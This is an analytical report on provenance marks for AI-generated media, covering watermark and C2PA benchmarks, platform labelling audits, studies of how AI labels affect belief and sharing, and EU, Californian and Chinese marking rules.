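In October, Kazempourradi and colleagues published a test of 25 watermark configurations on 85 images. They work for a company that develops provenance software, but the company made none of the watermarks tested. They measured bit accuracy, the share of hidden bits that a decoder reads correctly, which would be 50% from guessing alone. Eighteen configurations met their minimum standard, which included 95% bit accuracy after typical JPEG compression. All 18 also survived resizing, blur and changes in brightness, but cropping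 was a much bigger problem.

| Watermark | Hidden bits | Bit accuracy after JPEG | Images with the whole message intact after JPEG | Bit accuracy after cropping to a quarter of the area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixelSeal | 256 | 98.8% | 32% | 83% |
| Video Seal | 256 | 99.7% | 66% | 50% |
| TrustMark-Q | 100 | 100% | 100% | 51% |
| WAM | 32 | 99.4% | 92% | 96% |

*Selected results from Kazempourradi and colleagues. TrustMark is the only one of the four that corrects reading errors.*

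PixelSeal could still work for soft binding despite its low figure for whole messages, because a registry can search for the closest identifier instead of an exact one. Kazempourradi and colleagues count a match if 167 of the 256 bits agree, which happens by chance about 6 times in 10 million. An editor with a screenshot doesn't know which identifier to expect, so the registry has to compare the image with all of them. With a million registered identifiers, an unmarked image would produce 0.6 false matches on average, which is far too many. Requiring 190 bits would cut the chance to below one in 100 trillion per identifier, and a compressed PixelSeal image, with about 253 correct bits, would still match.

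This calculation assumes that a decoder reads random bits from an unmarked image, like coin tosses. Gowal and colleagues warn that this assumption is usually false. Kazempourradi and colleagues found that PixelSeal's readings followed the coin-toss pattern closely, but they had only 85 unmarked images. Finding no false matches in 85 images rules out only false-match rates above about 4%. To show a rate below 0.1%, they would have needed 3,688 images with no false matches.

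TrustMark's built-in detector raised many false alarms in this benchmark because its error correction accepts any bits close to a valid message. When the software instead compared the same readings with the expected identifier, it produced no false matches.

The benchmark also compared a watermark, TrustMark, with a fingerprint on a wider set of altered copies. TrustMark identified 62% of them, and the best fingerprint with a fully open licence identified 61%. TrustMark did better on copies with noise or added text, and the fingerprint did better on copies with added borders or slight rotation. Both did poorly on large crops and on screenshots in which the picture fills only part of the screen. OpenAI gives screenshots as an example of where a watermark can outlast metadata. That may well be true of SynthID, but these results suggest that it depends on how much of the screenshot the picture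 fills.

### Marks on part of an image

Some watermarks cover only one region of an image, for instance so that a company can trace a single product in an advertisement. *What Breaks Local Watermarks?* (Yao, Poór and colleagues, 2026) tested five methods in September on 800 images with 55 kinds of alteration. Even without alteration, WAM's bit accuracy was only 70%, compared with 99.4% after compression in the October benchmark. The likely reason is that the marked regions were small, covering only 9 to 15% of the image on average. Marks in larger regions were easier to read.

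Because the methods hide different numbers of bits, Yao and colleagues also calculated the probability that random guessing would do as well as the decoder. They counted a mark as readable if that probability was at most one in 1,000. After compression, only PixelSeal and MaskWM, a method designed for regions, met this threshold on average. MaskWM also changed the image the most. Geometric changes to the image damaged the marks more than compression did. Adding a signal for realigning the image helped MaskWM but made PixelSeal harder to read.

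AI editing damaged the marks even more. When an AI tool regenerated one part of an image, all five marks fell below the yardstick, even when the edit was far from the marked region. Copying the original pixels back everywhere outside the edited area made three marks readable again, so the damage came mainly from the tool subtly changing the whole image. Someone who uses AI to remove a stranger from a holiday photo could destroy its mark without knowing.

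The one-in-1,000 false-alarm rate is theoretical and based on the coin-toss assumption. Yao and colleagues did not measure false alarms on unmarked images.

Google's own tests, like both benchmarks, show that geometric changes are a weak point of open watermarks. After such changes, TrustMark-Q's detection rate was only about 41%, compared with 99.98% for SynthID-O. If tests outside Google confirm this, SynthID is far ahead of any watermark that people can download.

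### Why OpenAI uses both layers

OpenAI reasons that the signed metadata can hold more information, while the watermark is more likely to survive. It also had its products certified as conforming to C2PA so that platforms can read the metadata and pass it on.

The record probably doesn't let a checker trace many more images, because if a file still matches its original hash, nobody has altered the pixels and the watermark should be intact too. The record's main advantages are that it can show which tool made the picture and when, and that nobody produces a valid OpenAI signature by chance, whereas a watermark detector always has some false alarms. The record can also cover pictures too plain to hold an invisible mark. Gowal and colleagues say a provider may choose not to watermark nearly uniform images.

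The editor can upload the station picture to OpenAI's public checking tool. The tool should find both marks in the original file but may find only the watermark in a screenshot. In that case, the editor learns that the picture came from OpenAI but gets none of the details in the record. If the tool finds neither mark, the result is inconclusive. The tool's page describes the content it detects as "processed" by OpenAI's products, so a real photograph that someone retouched in ChatGPT may also give a positive result.

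Researchers have removed invisible watermarks and forged fingerprint matches. Signed metadata and watermarks can also contradict each other, for example if a camera's signed metadata doesn't mention AI but a detector finds an AI watermark in the same picture.

On 31 July 2026, OpenAI extended SynthID to audio from ChatGPT and its developer service, and let other companies build the check into their own software. A social network could run it on every upload automatically. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, the check looks for signed records only in images, so audio has just the watermark.

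The October benchmark suggests that watermarks may be unreliable for audio. AudioSeal, an open audio watermark, had a bit accuracy of 99.7% after ordinary MP3 compression. But over a broader set of alterations, its whole message survived in only 24% of copies, while a fingerprint identified 67%. AudioSeal's message is also only 16 bits long, so it allows 65,536 identifiers, too few for a large registry. SynthID may do much better, but the benchmark did not test it.

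### Models that people run without marks

OpenAI and Google can mark every picture their models make because they run the models on their own computers. Anyone can download an open image model and run it at home, where no company controls what happens after the picture is generated. A watermark like SynthID is added in a separate step after generation, and Gowal and colleagues consider it an advantage that a provider can easily turn this step off. Someone running a downloaded model can turn it off too. Signing is also a separate step, and nobody can make a home user's software do it.

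Some developers add watermarks by default. Stability AI, which makes the open Stable Diffusion models, uses a free watermarking library, though Gowal and colleagues say the library's use is hard to track. Kazempourradi and colleagues tested two methods from that library. After JPEG compression, the simpler method had a bit accuracy of 52%, hardly better than guessing, while the more elaborate one reached 97%. An image may therefore be untraceable even if the user leaves the default watermark on.

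Researchers have also built watermarks into the image model. Stable Signature retrains the part of the model that produces the final pixels, so that every picture comes out marked. This prevents people from leaving out the mark by accident, but anyone who has the whole model can change it. Gowal and colleagues list better security for open models as future work.

The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google's SynthID* notes that many image generators have little incentive to adopt marks. A person who wants to pass off a fake flood as real can use a generator that adds none. If the editor checked that image with OpenAI's tool, it would detect no signal, the same result as for a genuine photograph of a flooded station.

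## Tests of whether social platforms label AI images, and whether labels slow sharing

Few people on Instagram run a picture through OpenAI's checking tool before they repost it. The rest learn that it came from an AI system only if the platform detects the marks identifying it as AI-made at upload and shows a label. The label slows the picture's spread only if people share the picture less after seeing the label.

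### Indicator's two audits

Indicator, an online publication about digital deception, tested whether platforms label AI content in October 2025. Over three weeks it published 516 posts containing AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest did best, at 55%. TikTok labelled content from its own in-app tool and no other AI videos, while Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own generators. Meta, Pinterest and TikTok did not dispute the findings and described labelling as a work in progress.

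In March 2026, Indicator ran a second audit with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 14% (15 of 105 images) and was the only platform that had not improved since October. The size of the improvement elsewhere is uncertain because the October audit also included content from TikTok's own tool.

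### Mismatched metadata

IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, traced many of the March failures to file formats. Its Digital Source Type vocabulary includes a code for AI-generated media. Google, Meta and OpenAI all use this code, but Meta writes it in the image file's ordinary metadata, while OpenAI and Google put it inside a signed C2PA record. OpenAI and Google also use different versions of the C2PA standard.

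| Platform | OpenAI (simpler C2PA record) | Google (more complex C2PA record) | Meta (ordinary metadata) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | Recognized | Recognized | Missed |
| Pinterest | Recognized | Missed | Recognized |
| Instagram | Missed | Missed | Recognized for some images |

*What three platforms picked up in March 2026, based on IPTC's analysis.*

LinkedIn and Pinterest both scored 67%, probably because each recognized content from two of the three companies. If each company's tools made about a third of the files, a platform that always reads two formats and never reads the third will label two thirds of them. If this explanation is right, the platforms reliably recognized AI images whose format their software could read, and a few engineering changes would have raised their scores to nearly 100%.

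IPTC recommends that every generator write the code in both places. If OpenAI and Google had done so, Instagram could have labelled their images without changing its own software. IPTC maintains one of the two formats, but the argument doesn't depend on that. Indicator found that the device used for the upload also affected labelling.

Signed records are also rare on the open web. IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* page reports on a crawler that checks images from websites, many of them news outlets. By July 2026 it had examined 6,845 images and found 15 with a C2PA record, or 0.22%, so a reader who checks a news photo for a record will almost always find none. Four of the 15 came from IPTC's own site. Thirteen records were valid, one had an expired certificate, and one no longer matched its image, which had changed after signing. Most of the images examined probably never had a record, so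 the 0.22% doesn't measure how often records survive.

### Ten generators in September 2026

The September audit in *Drowning in AI Slop* covered more tools. The researchers asked ten popular generators for a hyperrealistic person walking down a street, as an image and as a video where the tool allowed both. They uploaded the 17 files from empty accounts and checked for labels 24 hours later.

| Platform | Indicator, March 2026 | *Drowning in AI Slop*, September 2026 |
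|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | Not tested |
| Pinterest | 67% | Not tested |
| YouTube | About half | 5 of 8 (63%) |
| TikTok | About a third | 10 of 17 (59%) |
| Instagram | 15 of 105 (14%) | 14 of 17 (82%) |
| X | Not tested | 7 of 17 (41%) |

*Share of uploaded AI files that each platform labelled.*

The platforms labelled 36 of 59 uploads (61%). Two of the files had only a visible watermark and no machine-readable mark. Excluding those files, the platforms labelled 34 of 52 uploads (65%), so they still did not label about a third of the uploads that had machine-readable marks.

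Instagram's jump from 14% to 82% is too large to be chance, even with 17 files. The simplest explanation is that it started reading more formats, since it now labelled everything from OpenAI, Google and Grok. YouTube, however, missed the one OpenAI video in September after labelling every OpenAI file in March. It did label a Luma video that had only a visible watermark, which it may have caught with its own detection system, introduced in May.

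The platforms also removed most of the metadata they had read. When the researchers downloaded their posts, most of the original signals were gone, except those that OpenAI's and Google's tools can detect. TikTok was the only platform that consistently wrote its AI label into the downloaded file. So if someone saves a labelled picture from X and posts it on LinkedIn, LinkedIn may have only a pixel watermark to identify it as AI-generated.

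### Posts by people who may not want a label

All three audits used unaltered files from the generator, so they measure how platforms handle images when users leave any marks intact. None included real photographs, so the audits don't measure how often platforms wrongly label those as AI.

*Drowning in AI Slop* collected 10,722 of other people's posts from Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube in late August. Three researchers examined a random 500 by hand. Among posts found with keywords such as "flood" and "war", they identified 43 deepfakes, meaning realistic synthetic content that a viewer could take for genuine. Platforms had labeled 14 of the 43, or 33%. With so few cases, the true rate for such posts could be anywhere from about 20% to 48%. Deepfakes across the whole sample had a median of 160,000 views.

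The researchers counted only posts with clear signs of AI, so the most convincing fakes are missing from these figures. Platforms may label those less often, though five posts that the researchers could not identify as synthetic did have a platform label. Presumably a machine-readable mark had survived or the poster had disclosed the use of AI.

Many labels still depend on creators disclosing that they used AI. Creators had applied 37% of the AI labels on TikTok and 42% of those on Instagram. Even so, that is a large change from a year earlier, when *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025), an audit of TikTok and Instagram, found only one label that TikTok itself had added. Some labels are also easy to miss. On Instagram, 40% appeared only in the post's description, which takes one or two clicks to open.

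### What people say they would share

In the largest experiments on AI labels for images, the labels reduced belief in a post's claim but barely changed people's willingness to share it. Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, showed 7,579 Americans one post each, containing an AI-generated image that journalists or fact-checkers had identified as misleading. Some participants saw no label, and others saw one of several labels under the image. All participants then rated how likely they would be to share the post and, after an unrelated task, how much they believed its claim.

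In the first experiment, a label reading "AI-Generated" lowered belief by 0.14 standard deviations, enough to move an average participant to about the 44th percentile of those who saw no label. The effect on willingness to share was −0.04 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.15 to 0.08. The second experiment, which used slightly different wording, found an effect of −0.07, with an interval from −0.18 to 0.04. Weighting the two by their precision gives roughly −0.06, with an interval from −0.14 to 0.02. This rules out a large effect on willingness to share, but not a small one.

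The label's wording made a difference. In the first experiment, the labels "Artificial", "Manipulated" and "False", none of which mentioned AI, all reduced willingness to share. Participants apparently took "AI-Generated" as a reason to doubt the picture, but less as a reason not to share it. People share things for reasons other than believing them, for instance because they are funny.

Both experiments date from late 2023, when many people knew little about generative AI. Some participants said they hadn't noticed the label at first, and more people would miss it in a busy feed.

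Labeling AI-written text had a similar effect. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, had 1,601 Americans read AI-written political messages with an AI label, a label naming a human author, or no label. In the regression results from the paper's 2025 preprint, the average sharing score was about 44 with the AI label, 1.7 points lower than with no label. This difference was well within the margin of error of about 3.8 points. The AI label also did not significantly affect how persuasive the messages were.

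Labels seem to matter more for posts by influencers and brands. In *AI Content Labeling and User Engagement on Social Media*, Seeger, Wessel and Lehrer (2026) showed Instagram profiles to 325 people in one experiment and 371 in another. According to Sørensen's summary for Copenhagen Business School, participants were less willing to like or share posts with AI labels, especially emotional ones.

### What people did on TikTok

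These results all come from people saying what they would do. Carney, Riveros and Tully (2026) also studied what people did on TikTok after it introduced its disclosure policy. The data set covered 1,135,817 posts from 8,650 accounts, according to Science Says, a newsletter that summarizes marketing research. Posts with an AI disclosure got 7 to 8% fewer likes, and a combined measure of engagement that included comments and shares was about 7% lower.

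The summary gives no separate figure for shares. TikTok also didn't assign the labels at random, so some of the gap may come from differences between the posts, for example if creators use AI when they have less time. Eight experiments by the same researchers make it more likely that disclosure itself has an effect. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* found no significant difference in engagement between labelled and unlabelled AI content on TikTok, but this kind of audit may well be too small to detect a 7% difference.

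The experiments also suggest that engagement fell because people felt less connected to a creator who used AI. One reason was that they assumed the creator had made less effort. The drop disappeared when the AI tool seemed to require skill. If this is right, the effect may not carry over to the posts that worry regulators most, such as a fake image of a flood from an anonymous account, because viewers have no bond with that account to lose, as they do with an illustrator who discloses using AI.

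### Reposts before and after a fact-check note

The best evidence that a notice attached to a post can reduce sharing comes from Community Notes on X. Users propose short corrections to misleading posts, and X displays a correction once enough contributors who usually disagree rate it helpful.

Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes Moderate Engagement With and Diffusion of False Information Online*, estimated how many reposts the same posts would have received without a note. After a note appeared, reposts were 46.1% lower than that estimate. Over a post's whole life, the reduction was only 11.6%, because most of the sharing had happened before the note appeared. They also found that the effect depended on how quickly the note appeared. The ratio of the two figures suggests that only about a quarter of a typical post's reposts were still to come when the note appeared.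 A note with the same effect would have prevented about twice as many reposts if it had appeared when half were still to come.

Notes are usually slow to appear. ISD, a research organization that studies extremism and disinformation, found a median delay of more than 15 hours between a misleading post and a helpful note, although posts get most of their views and engagement in the first hours. During Hurricanes Helene and Milton in 2024, only 10% of the widely shared false claims ISD sampled got a visible note, and those notes took 46 hours on average.

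This can explain why *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?* found no significant reduction in engagement with misleading posts around the time X introduced the feature. If 10% of false posts get a note and each of those loses 11.6% of its reposts, total reposts of false posts fall by about 1%. So small a change would be hard to detect in a study of the whole platform, even if every note worked as Slaughter and colleagues estimate.

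Software can add an AI label at upload, much sooner than a note can appear. A label as persuasive as a note would affect all of a post's reposts instead of only the last quarter. But an AI label gives people much less reason to stop sharing. Volunteers write notes for posts they consider misleading, and explain what is wrong with a particular claim. An AI label only describes how someone made the picture, and platforms apply it to cartoons and fake war footage alike. In the experiments by Wittenberg and colleagues, a label reading "False" reduced willingness to share, but one reading "AI-Generated" did not. The 46.1% is therefore better treated as an optimistic upper limit on the effect of AI labels than as an estimate of it.

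### Confusing "made by AI" with "false"

*Beyond AI-Generated Labels* argues that visible labels encourage people to judge truth by a picture's origin. Readers who use labels this way will doubt an accurate paper because a researcher used a model to tidy its prose, and believe a propagandist's lies because they were written by hand and carry no label.

Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, tested both errors. They showed 1,354 people in the EU and the US true and false claims, some with AI-generated images and some with human-made ones. One group saw no labels, a second saw an "AI-Generated" label on the AI images, and a third saw labels that were sometimes wrong.

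People used the label as a shortcut rather than a reminder to think about truth in general, which should have helped the second and third groups judge all the claims better. They became slightly better at rejecting false claims with AI images, judging these posts correctly 84.9% of the time when the image had a label and 82.1% when it didn't. But they also became less willing to believe true claims with AI images, and more willing to believe false claims with human-made images. Overall, people who saw labels were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones. This decline was barely statistically significant (p = 0.046), so the pattern of errors is stronger evidence.

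The Debrief, a science news site, describes an experiment with more than 400 people in which an AI label made false posts about science more credible and correct ones less credible. This contradicts the finding for false claims with AI images but agrees with the finding that labels can reduce belief in true claims.

Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026), in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, showed 877 Instagram users in Germany six AI images and six news photographs. In two of the three groups, a random half of the AI images had a label. Participants rated whether each event had really happened, and the researchers rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1. Labels lowered the ratings of labelled images by about 0.09. Seeing labels also raised the ratings of unlabelled images by 0.019, about a fifth as much.

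Part of that increase is welcome, because many of the unlabelled images were real. The increase was 0.024 for real photographs and 0.011 for unlabelled AI images, though the second figure was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The study was too small to show whether the two effects differ.

The figures allow a rough estimate of when labels do more harm than good. Suppose a platform labels a share s of its fakes. Average belief in fakes falls if the loss for labelled ones exceeds the gain for the rest:

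0.091 × s > 0.019 × (1 − s)

This holds when s is above about 17%. With the lower figure of 0.011 for AI images, the threshold is about 11%. Instagram's 14% in March falls between the two, while the 33% for deepfakes on risky topics in September is above both. The calculation assumes that unlabelled fakes gain the same amount however common labels are. They probably gain less when labels are rare, which would make labelling less likely to do net harm at low rates. False reassurance is a real harm, but on this evidence it is smaller than the benefit of labelling on most platforms. However, the benefit comes from labelled fakes and the harm from unlabelled ones, so anyone who removes the marks from a fake can exploit the false reassurance.

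One possible remedy is to label real photographs as well. Pawelczyk and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on news headlines, in which "Verified" labels on checked stories offset the unwanted boost for unchecked ones, and suggest that a "Human-made" label might do the same for images. Another remedy is to add a warning when an image is misleading as well as synthetic. In the second experiment by Wittenberg and colleagues, a label with both pieces of information lowered belief by 0.34 standard deviations. However, someone must first judge whether the post is misleading, which brings back the delays of fact-checking.

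*Beyond AI-Generated Labels* favors having authors explain how they used AI and what they checked, and having schools and institutions teach people to assess information. This suits a researcher who used AI to tidy a paper much better than a binary label. It does little against an anonymous account posting a fake war video, because the account's owner has no reason to explain anything. The paper accepts that watermarks are useful against bot networks and other automated content.

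### Multiplying the steps

The total effect of labels on sharing is the product of three steps:

reduction in reposts = share of marks that survive × share of those that get a label × reduction per labelled post

The percentages below are hypothetical, although the 7% resembles the TikTok estimate for engagement and the 46% is the effect of a fact-check note.

| Case | Marks that survive until upload | Surviving marks that get a label | Fewer reposts per labelled post | Fewer reposts overall |
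|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 70% | 60% | 7% | 2.9% |
| Every mark survives | 100% | 60% | 7% | 4.2% |
| Every surviving mark gets a label | 70% | 100% | 7% | 4.9% |
| Both | 100% | 100% | 7% | 7% |
| Label as effective as a note | 70% | 60% | 46% | 19% |

In the starting case, 42% of the fakes get a label, but reposts fall by only about 3%. If watermarks and platforms both worked perfectly, reposts would fall by 7%. A more persuasive label would do far more than either improvement, so the main limit in this example is that viewers respond weakly to labels.

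Even the 19% in the last row would not stop the fakes from spreading. Suppose each copy normally leads to 1.2 more (R = 1.2). A label that cuts reposts by 46% lowers R to about 0.65, so the labelled chains die out. But copies of an unlabelled fake are usually unlabelled too. For the 58% of fakes without a label, R stays at 1.2 and the number of copies keeps growing.

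## The EU's marking rules for AI content

A platform can label AI images by reading their marks only if the companies that generate the images add marks. For years, each company decided for itself whether to do so. Since August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required companies that offer AI systems in the EU to mark what those systems produce. This requirement does not cover the platforms where most people see that content.

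### What Article 50 requires

The Act distinguishes providers, which develop AI systems and offer them under their own name, from deployers, which use those systems professionally. If an advertising agency makes a video with an OpenAI tool, OpenAI is the provider and the agency is the deployer.

Providers must mark AI-generated or manipulated audio, images, video and text in a form that software can read, and make that content detectable. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) treat these as two separate duties, so a company that marks its images but provides no way to read the mark breaks the law. As far as technically feasible, detection must be accurate on unaltered content, withstand ordinary alterations and deliberate attacks, work across different companies' systems, and help people recognize AI content.

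Deployers must disclose deep fakes with a label that people can see or hear, and can't rely on the provider's hidden mark. The Commission reads "deep fake" broadly to include people or places that don't exist but plausibly could, so a realistic flood at an invented railway station counts, but a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower doesn't. In films and satire, deployers may disclose deep fakes in a way that doesn't spoil the work.

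Deployers must also label AI text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed its substance, not just its spelling, and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. Newspapers that meet both conditions are exempt, so in practice the duty falls mainly on sites that publish AI text without this review.

Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small companies, the lower of the two applies. National authorities do most of the enforcement, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. The Commission's AI Office handles systems whose provider also made the underlying model, such as ChatGPT and Gemini.

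### What needs no mark

Article 50 exempts standard editing, changes that don't substantially alter the user's material, and systems that the law authorizes for detecting or investigating crime. The European Commission counts grammar correction, noise reduction and translation as minor changes, but summaries need a mark, as do photos to which an AI tool has added a person. If a press officer has Claude translate a statement, the translation may therefore carry a watermark that the law doesn't require.

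The rules don't require marks on source code (including its comments), very short outputs such as image captions, or messages that agents exchange without any human reading them. They also don't cover an agent's web requests or intermediate reasoning. Article 50 therefore does very little about agent artifacts. For example, a configuration file that an agent writes can spread through a company's systems without any sign of where it came from.

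Open models leave a more serious gap. A company that releases a complete AI system under an open-source licence has the same marking duty as any other provider. A company that releases only a model for others to build into their own software has no marking duty, though the Commission encourages it to build marks in. A business that turns the model into a product becomes a provider and must mark the output, but a hobbyist can download the model and generate unmarked content at home.

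Private individuals have no duty to label deep fakes, even when they post them on social media, which the Commission gives as an example of personal use. The company that provides the AI tool must still mark the file, and a person who regularly earns money from such posts counts as a deployer. An anonymous account that regularly posts deep fakes of floods for advertising income would therefore have to label them, but an authority would need to find out who runs the account before it could enforce this.

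### When the duties start

| Date | What starts |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Deployers must label deep fakes and public-interest text. Providers must mark output from newly launched systems. |
| 2 December 2026 | Providers must also mark output from systems that were on the market before 2 August. |
| 2 February 2027 | Companies that have signed the Code of Practice must have a way to make their watermark detectors work together. |

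The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a late amendment to the Act, set the December date. The extra four months apply only to providers' marking and detection duties. The amendment also bans AI systems that make intimate images of real people without their consent.

None of the dates applies to images and videos that already existed, so people can keep reposting a deep fake from July 2026 for years without anyone having to mark or label it. The rule for text is different. An article that an AI system wrote in July needs a label if a website publishes it in September.

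### What the Code of Practice adds

Article 50 doesn't prescribe a marking method. The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) sets out what providers should do in practice. Six independent experts appointed by the AI Office wrote it, and the Commission published it on 10 June 2026.

Companies can choose whether to sign the Code. Signatories can use it to show that they comply with Article 50. The European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026) says that companies that don't sign must justify their own methods, may have to compare them with the Code's measures, and may receive more requests for information. By 18 November, 266 organizations had signed, 103 of them as providers (European Commission, 2026). The providers include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI.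 Adobe, ElevenLabs, Midjourney, TikTok and the company behind Grok were not on the list, but Article 50 still applies to them.

Signatories must mark images, audio and video with both digitally signed metadata and an invisible watermark. OpenAI already used this combination for its images. Text inside a file such as a PDF also needs both. Text that people copy out of a chat window can't hold metadata, so a watermark alone is enough. The Code doesn't name a metadata standard, but IPTC (2026) considers C2PA the only technology that fits the Code's description.

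The watermark requirement has an exception for "very short text", currently defined as less than 200 text tokens, or roughly 150 words. Bontcheva and colleagues chose that length because current methods achieve "at least a basic level of reliability" there, and they expect the threshold to fall. OpenAI's test results suggest that reliability at that length is only basic. The exception also covers most replies and comments on social media, so a network of bots that posts two-sentence opinions could use a compliant model and leave no watermark.

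Signatories may also keep fingerprints or logs of what their systems produce, so they can later check whether a text or picture came from those systems. The law firm Freshfields notes that the first draft required this "where necessary". In the final version it is optional, and "fingerprinting or logging alone is not considered sufficient". Signatories that do it may record outputs but not prompts, and must let users control what is kept and for how long.

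### Rules against stripping marks

The Code also covers marks after an image leaves its generator. If someone makes a picture with Google's tools and then has ChatGPT change the sky, OpenAI must keep Google's metadata in the new version as far as is technically feasible. Signatories' terms must forbid users to deliberately remove or tamper with metadata marks, and signatories may not sell or promote tools for circumventing marks. Providers of open-source systems only have to mention in their documentation that leaving the marks in place is good practice.

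The duty to keep marks and the terms' ban on removing them both concern metadata. The Code doesn't require the terms to forbid removing watermarks, although watermarks matter most once the metadata is gone. Such a ban is weak protection anyway, because the provider can close an offender's account but can't restore the mark on copies already in circulation. Bontcheva and colleagues acknowledge that signatories can't guarantee others will comply.

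Under the Code, a watermark and its detector should together withstand screenshots, cropping, printing and scanning and, for text, paraphrasing and repeated translation. No text watermark with published results, including OpenAI's, comes close to meeting this standard. A watermark that falls short can still comply, because the requirement applies only "to the extent technically feasible".

The Code sets no minimum detection rate and no maximum false alarm rate. Signatories must show "low error rates" on varied samples, and they may use their own internal tests until recognized benchmarks exist. A regulator can ask to see the results, but outsiders can't tell from a company's signature whether its detector finds 99% or 60% of marked images after compression.

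### Detectors, and who may use them

Under the Code, "Signatories will make the detection solution available free of charge". Companies with fewer than a million monthly users may charge heavy users if the service is expensive to run, but not regulators, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers or civil society groups. The detector must be open to the public if the public may see the content. A company that retires a detector must provide a new one that still reads its old marks. A company that closes down must give its detector to the authorities, because otherwise its marks could become unreadable.

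Text detectors make more mistakes than detectors for other content, so signatories may make an exception for text and restrict its detectors to verified experts until better ones exist. Anthropic and OpenAI do this.

Even with open detectors, a checker has to know which one to try. IPTC said in June that once an image had lost its metadata, fact-checkers had to upload it to each company's tool by hand. Using more detectors also raises the chance of a false alarm. If a fact-checker runs a genuine photograph through 20 detectors, each with a 1% false-alarm rate and independent errors, the chance that at least one wrongly flags it is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. With a 0.1% rate, the chance is about 2%.

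The February 2027 deadline addresses this problem. Signatories can adopt a standard way of sending one query to many detectors, put a publicly readable "signpost" in the content that identifies the right detector, build a shared detector, or find something comparable. A signpost seems likely to cause the fewest false alarms, since the checker then needs only one detector, but it has to survive the same cropping and compression as the watermark. According to Freshfields, an earlier draft of the Code required a publicly readable watermark for images, audio and video. The final version lists it as one of several options.

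### Platforms and the Digital Services Act

Instagram can strip the metadata from a ChatGPT image without breaching Article 50. The European Commission says platforms that only distribute other people's AI content are not deployers. They are "strongly encouraged" to preserve marks and help people detect AI content, but don't have to do either. The Code likewise only encourages signatories that run a platform to preserve metadata there. Meta has signed the Code, so it must mark images its own generator makes, but the Code doesn't require it to keep the marks on images people upload to Instagram.

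The platforms that removed most of the marks from the test posts in *Drowning in AI Slop* did not violate the AI Act by doing so.

The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, partly fills the gap. It requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce the risks they pose to society, including the effects of disinformation on elections. Article 35 lists prominent marking of deceptive images, audio and video among the measures a platform may take. This covers fakes made with any tool, including Photoshop. But a platform that reduces the risk adequately in some other way doesn't have to label anything, and smaller platforms have no such duty. The Commission expects the AI Act's marks to make risk assessment easier, which seems right if platforms read them.

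A marked picture can still be illegal. If someone reports a labelled deep fake as illegal, the platform has to judge it as it would any other image.

### California and China

California and China both give platforms direct duties. California's AI Transparency Act took effect on 2 August 2026, the same day as Article 50. A 2025 amendment, Assembly Bill 853, extends the law to large platforms from 1 January 2027. They will have to check content for provenance data that follows a widely adopted standard and tell users when the data identifies AI content. They must also not knowingly remove the data where keeping it is technically feasible. The law covers images, video and audio, but not text.

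China's labelling measures, which have applied since 1 September 2025, go further than the EU's rules. A platform must check uploaded files for metadata that identifies AI content and, if it finds any, label the post as AI-generated. If it finds no such metadata but the user declares the use of AI, it must label the post as possibly AI-generated. If it finds only other traces of AI, it must label the post as suspected AI content.

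Platforms' duties differ across the EU, California and China when someone uploads a fake flood photo after removing its metadata. The EU's AI Act puts no duty on the platform. Under California's law, the platform has nothing to read unless a watermark leads it back to the lost record. China's rules require the platform to add a label if it notices signs of AI. This catches more fakes, but platforms can also mistakenly put a public label on a real photograph. An audit that uploaded the same files, including genuine photos, in all three places would show what the extra duties achieve and how many false labels they cause.

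### A test of thirteen companies' detectors

In August 2026, Indicator and the human rights organization WITNESS looked for the detectors that the new laws require. They chose thirteen companies with enough traffic to fall under the Californian law, whose threshold is one million users. They included Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Adobe, Midjourney, TikTok, and makers of AI avatars, voices and music. They left out Anthropic because its models don't generate photorealistic images or video.

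Seven of the thirteen companies did not appear to have a dedicated public detector. In 243 tests of the other six companies' tools, only one tool correctly identified every image made by its own company's generator. This standard is strict, since a single missed image counts as failure, but recognizing its own company's images is the easiest task for a detector.

Indicator describes the seven missing detectors as apparent breaches of current law, which is a fair reading for California. In the EU, however, systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply, so a missing detector in August was a breach only if the system was newly launched. Repeating the test now would give much better evidence about compliance with Article 50. By 5 December the duty had applied to older systems for only three days, too short for a meaningful record of enforcement.

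To judge whether the rules work, researchers would need to know what share of AI content online has a readable mark, how often people check for one, and whether marked fakes spread less than they otherwise would. The count of signatories and the detector test don't measure any of these.

### The dispute over mandatory marking

Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president for technology, argues in the Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) that Europeans have a right to know when AI has made or altered what they see, hear or read. On this view, a label can serve its purpose even if it doesn't stop anyone from sharing a picture. Bontcheva and colleagues add that labels are meant to inform people about a picture's artificial origin, not its trustworthiness. The labelling experiments found that readers often confuse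 the two, but this is more a reason to improve labels than to abandon marking.

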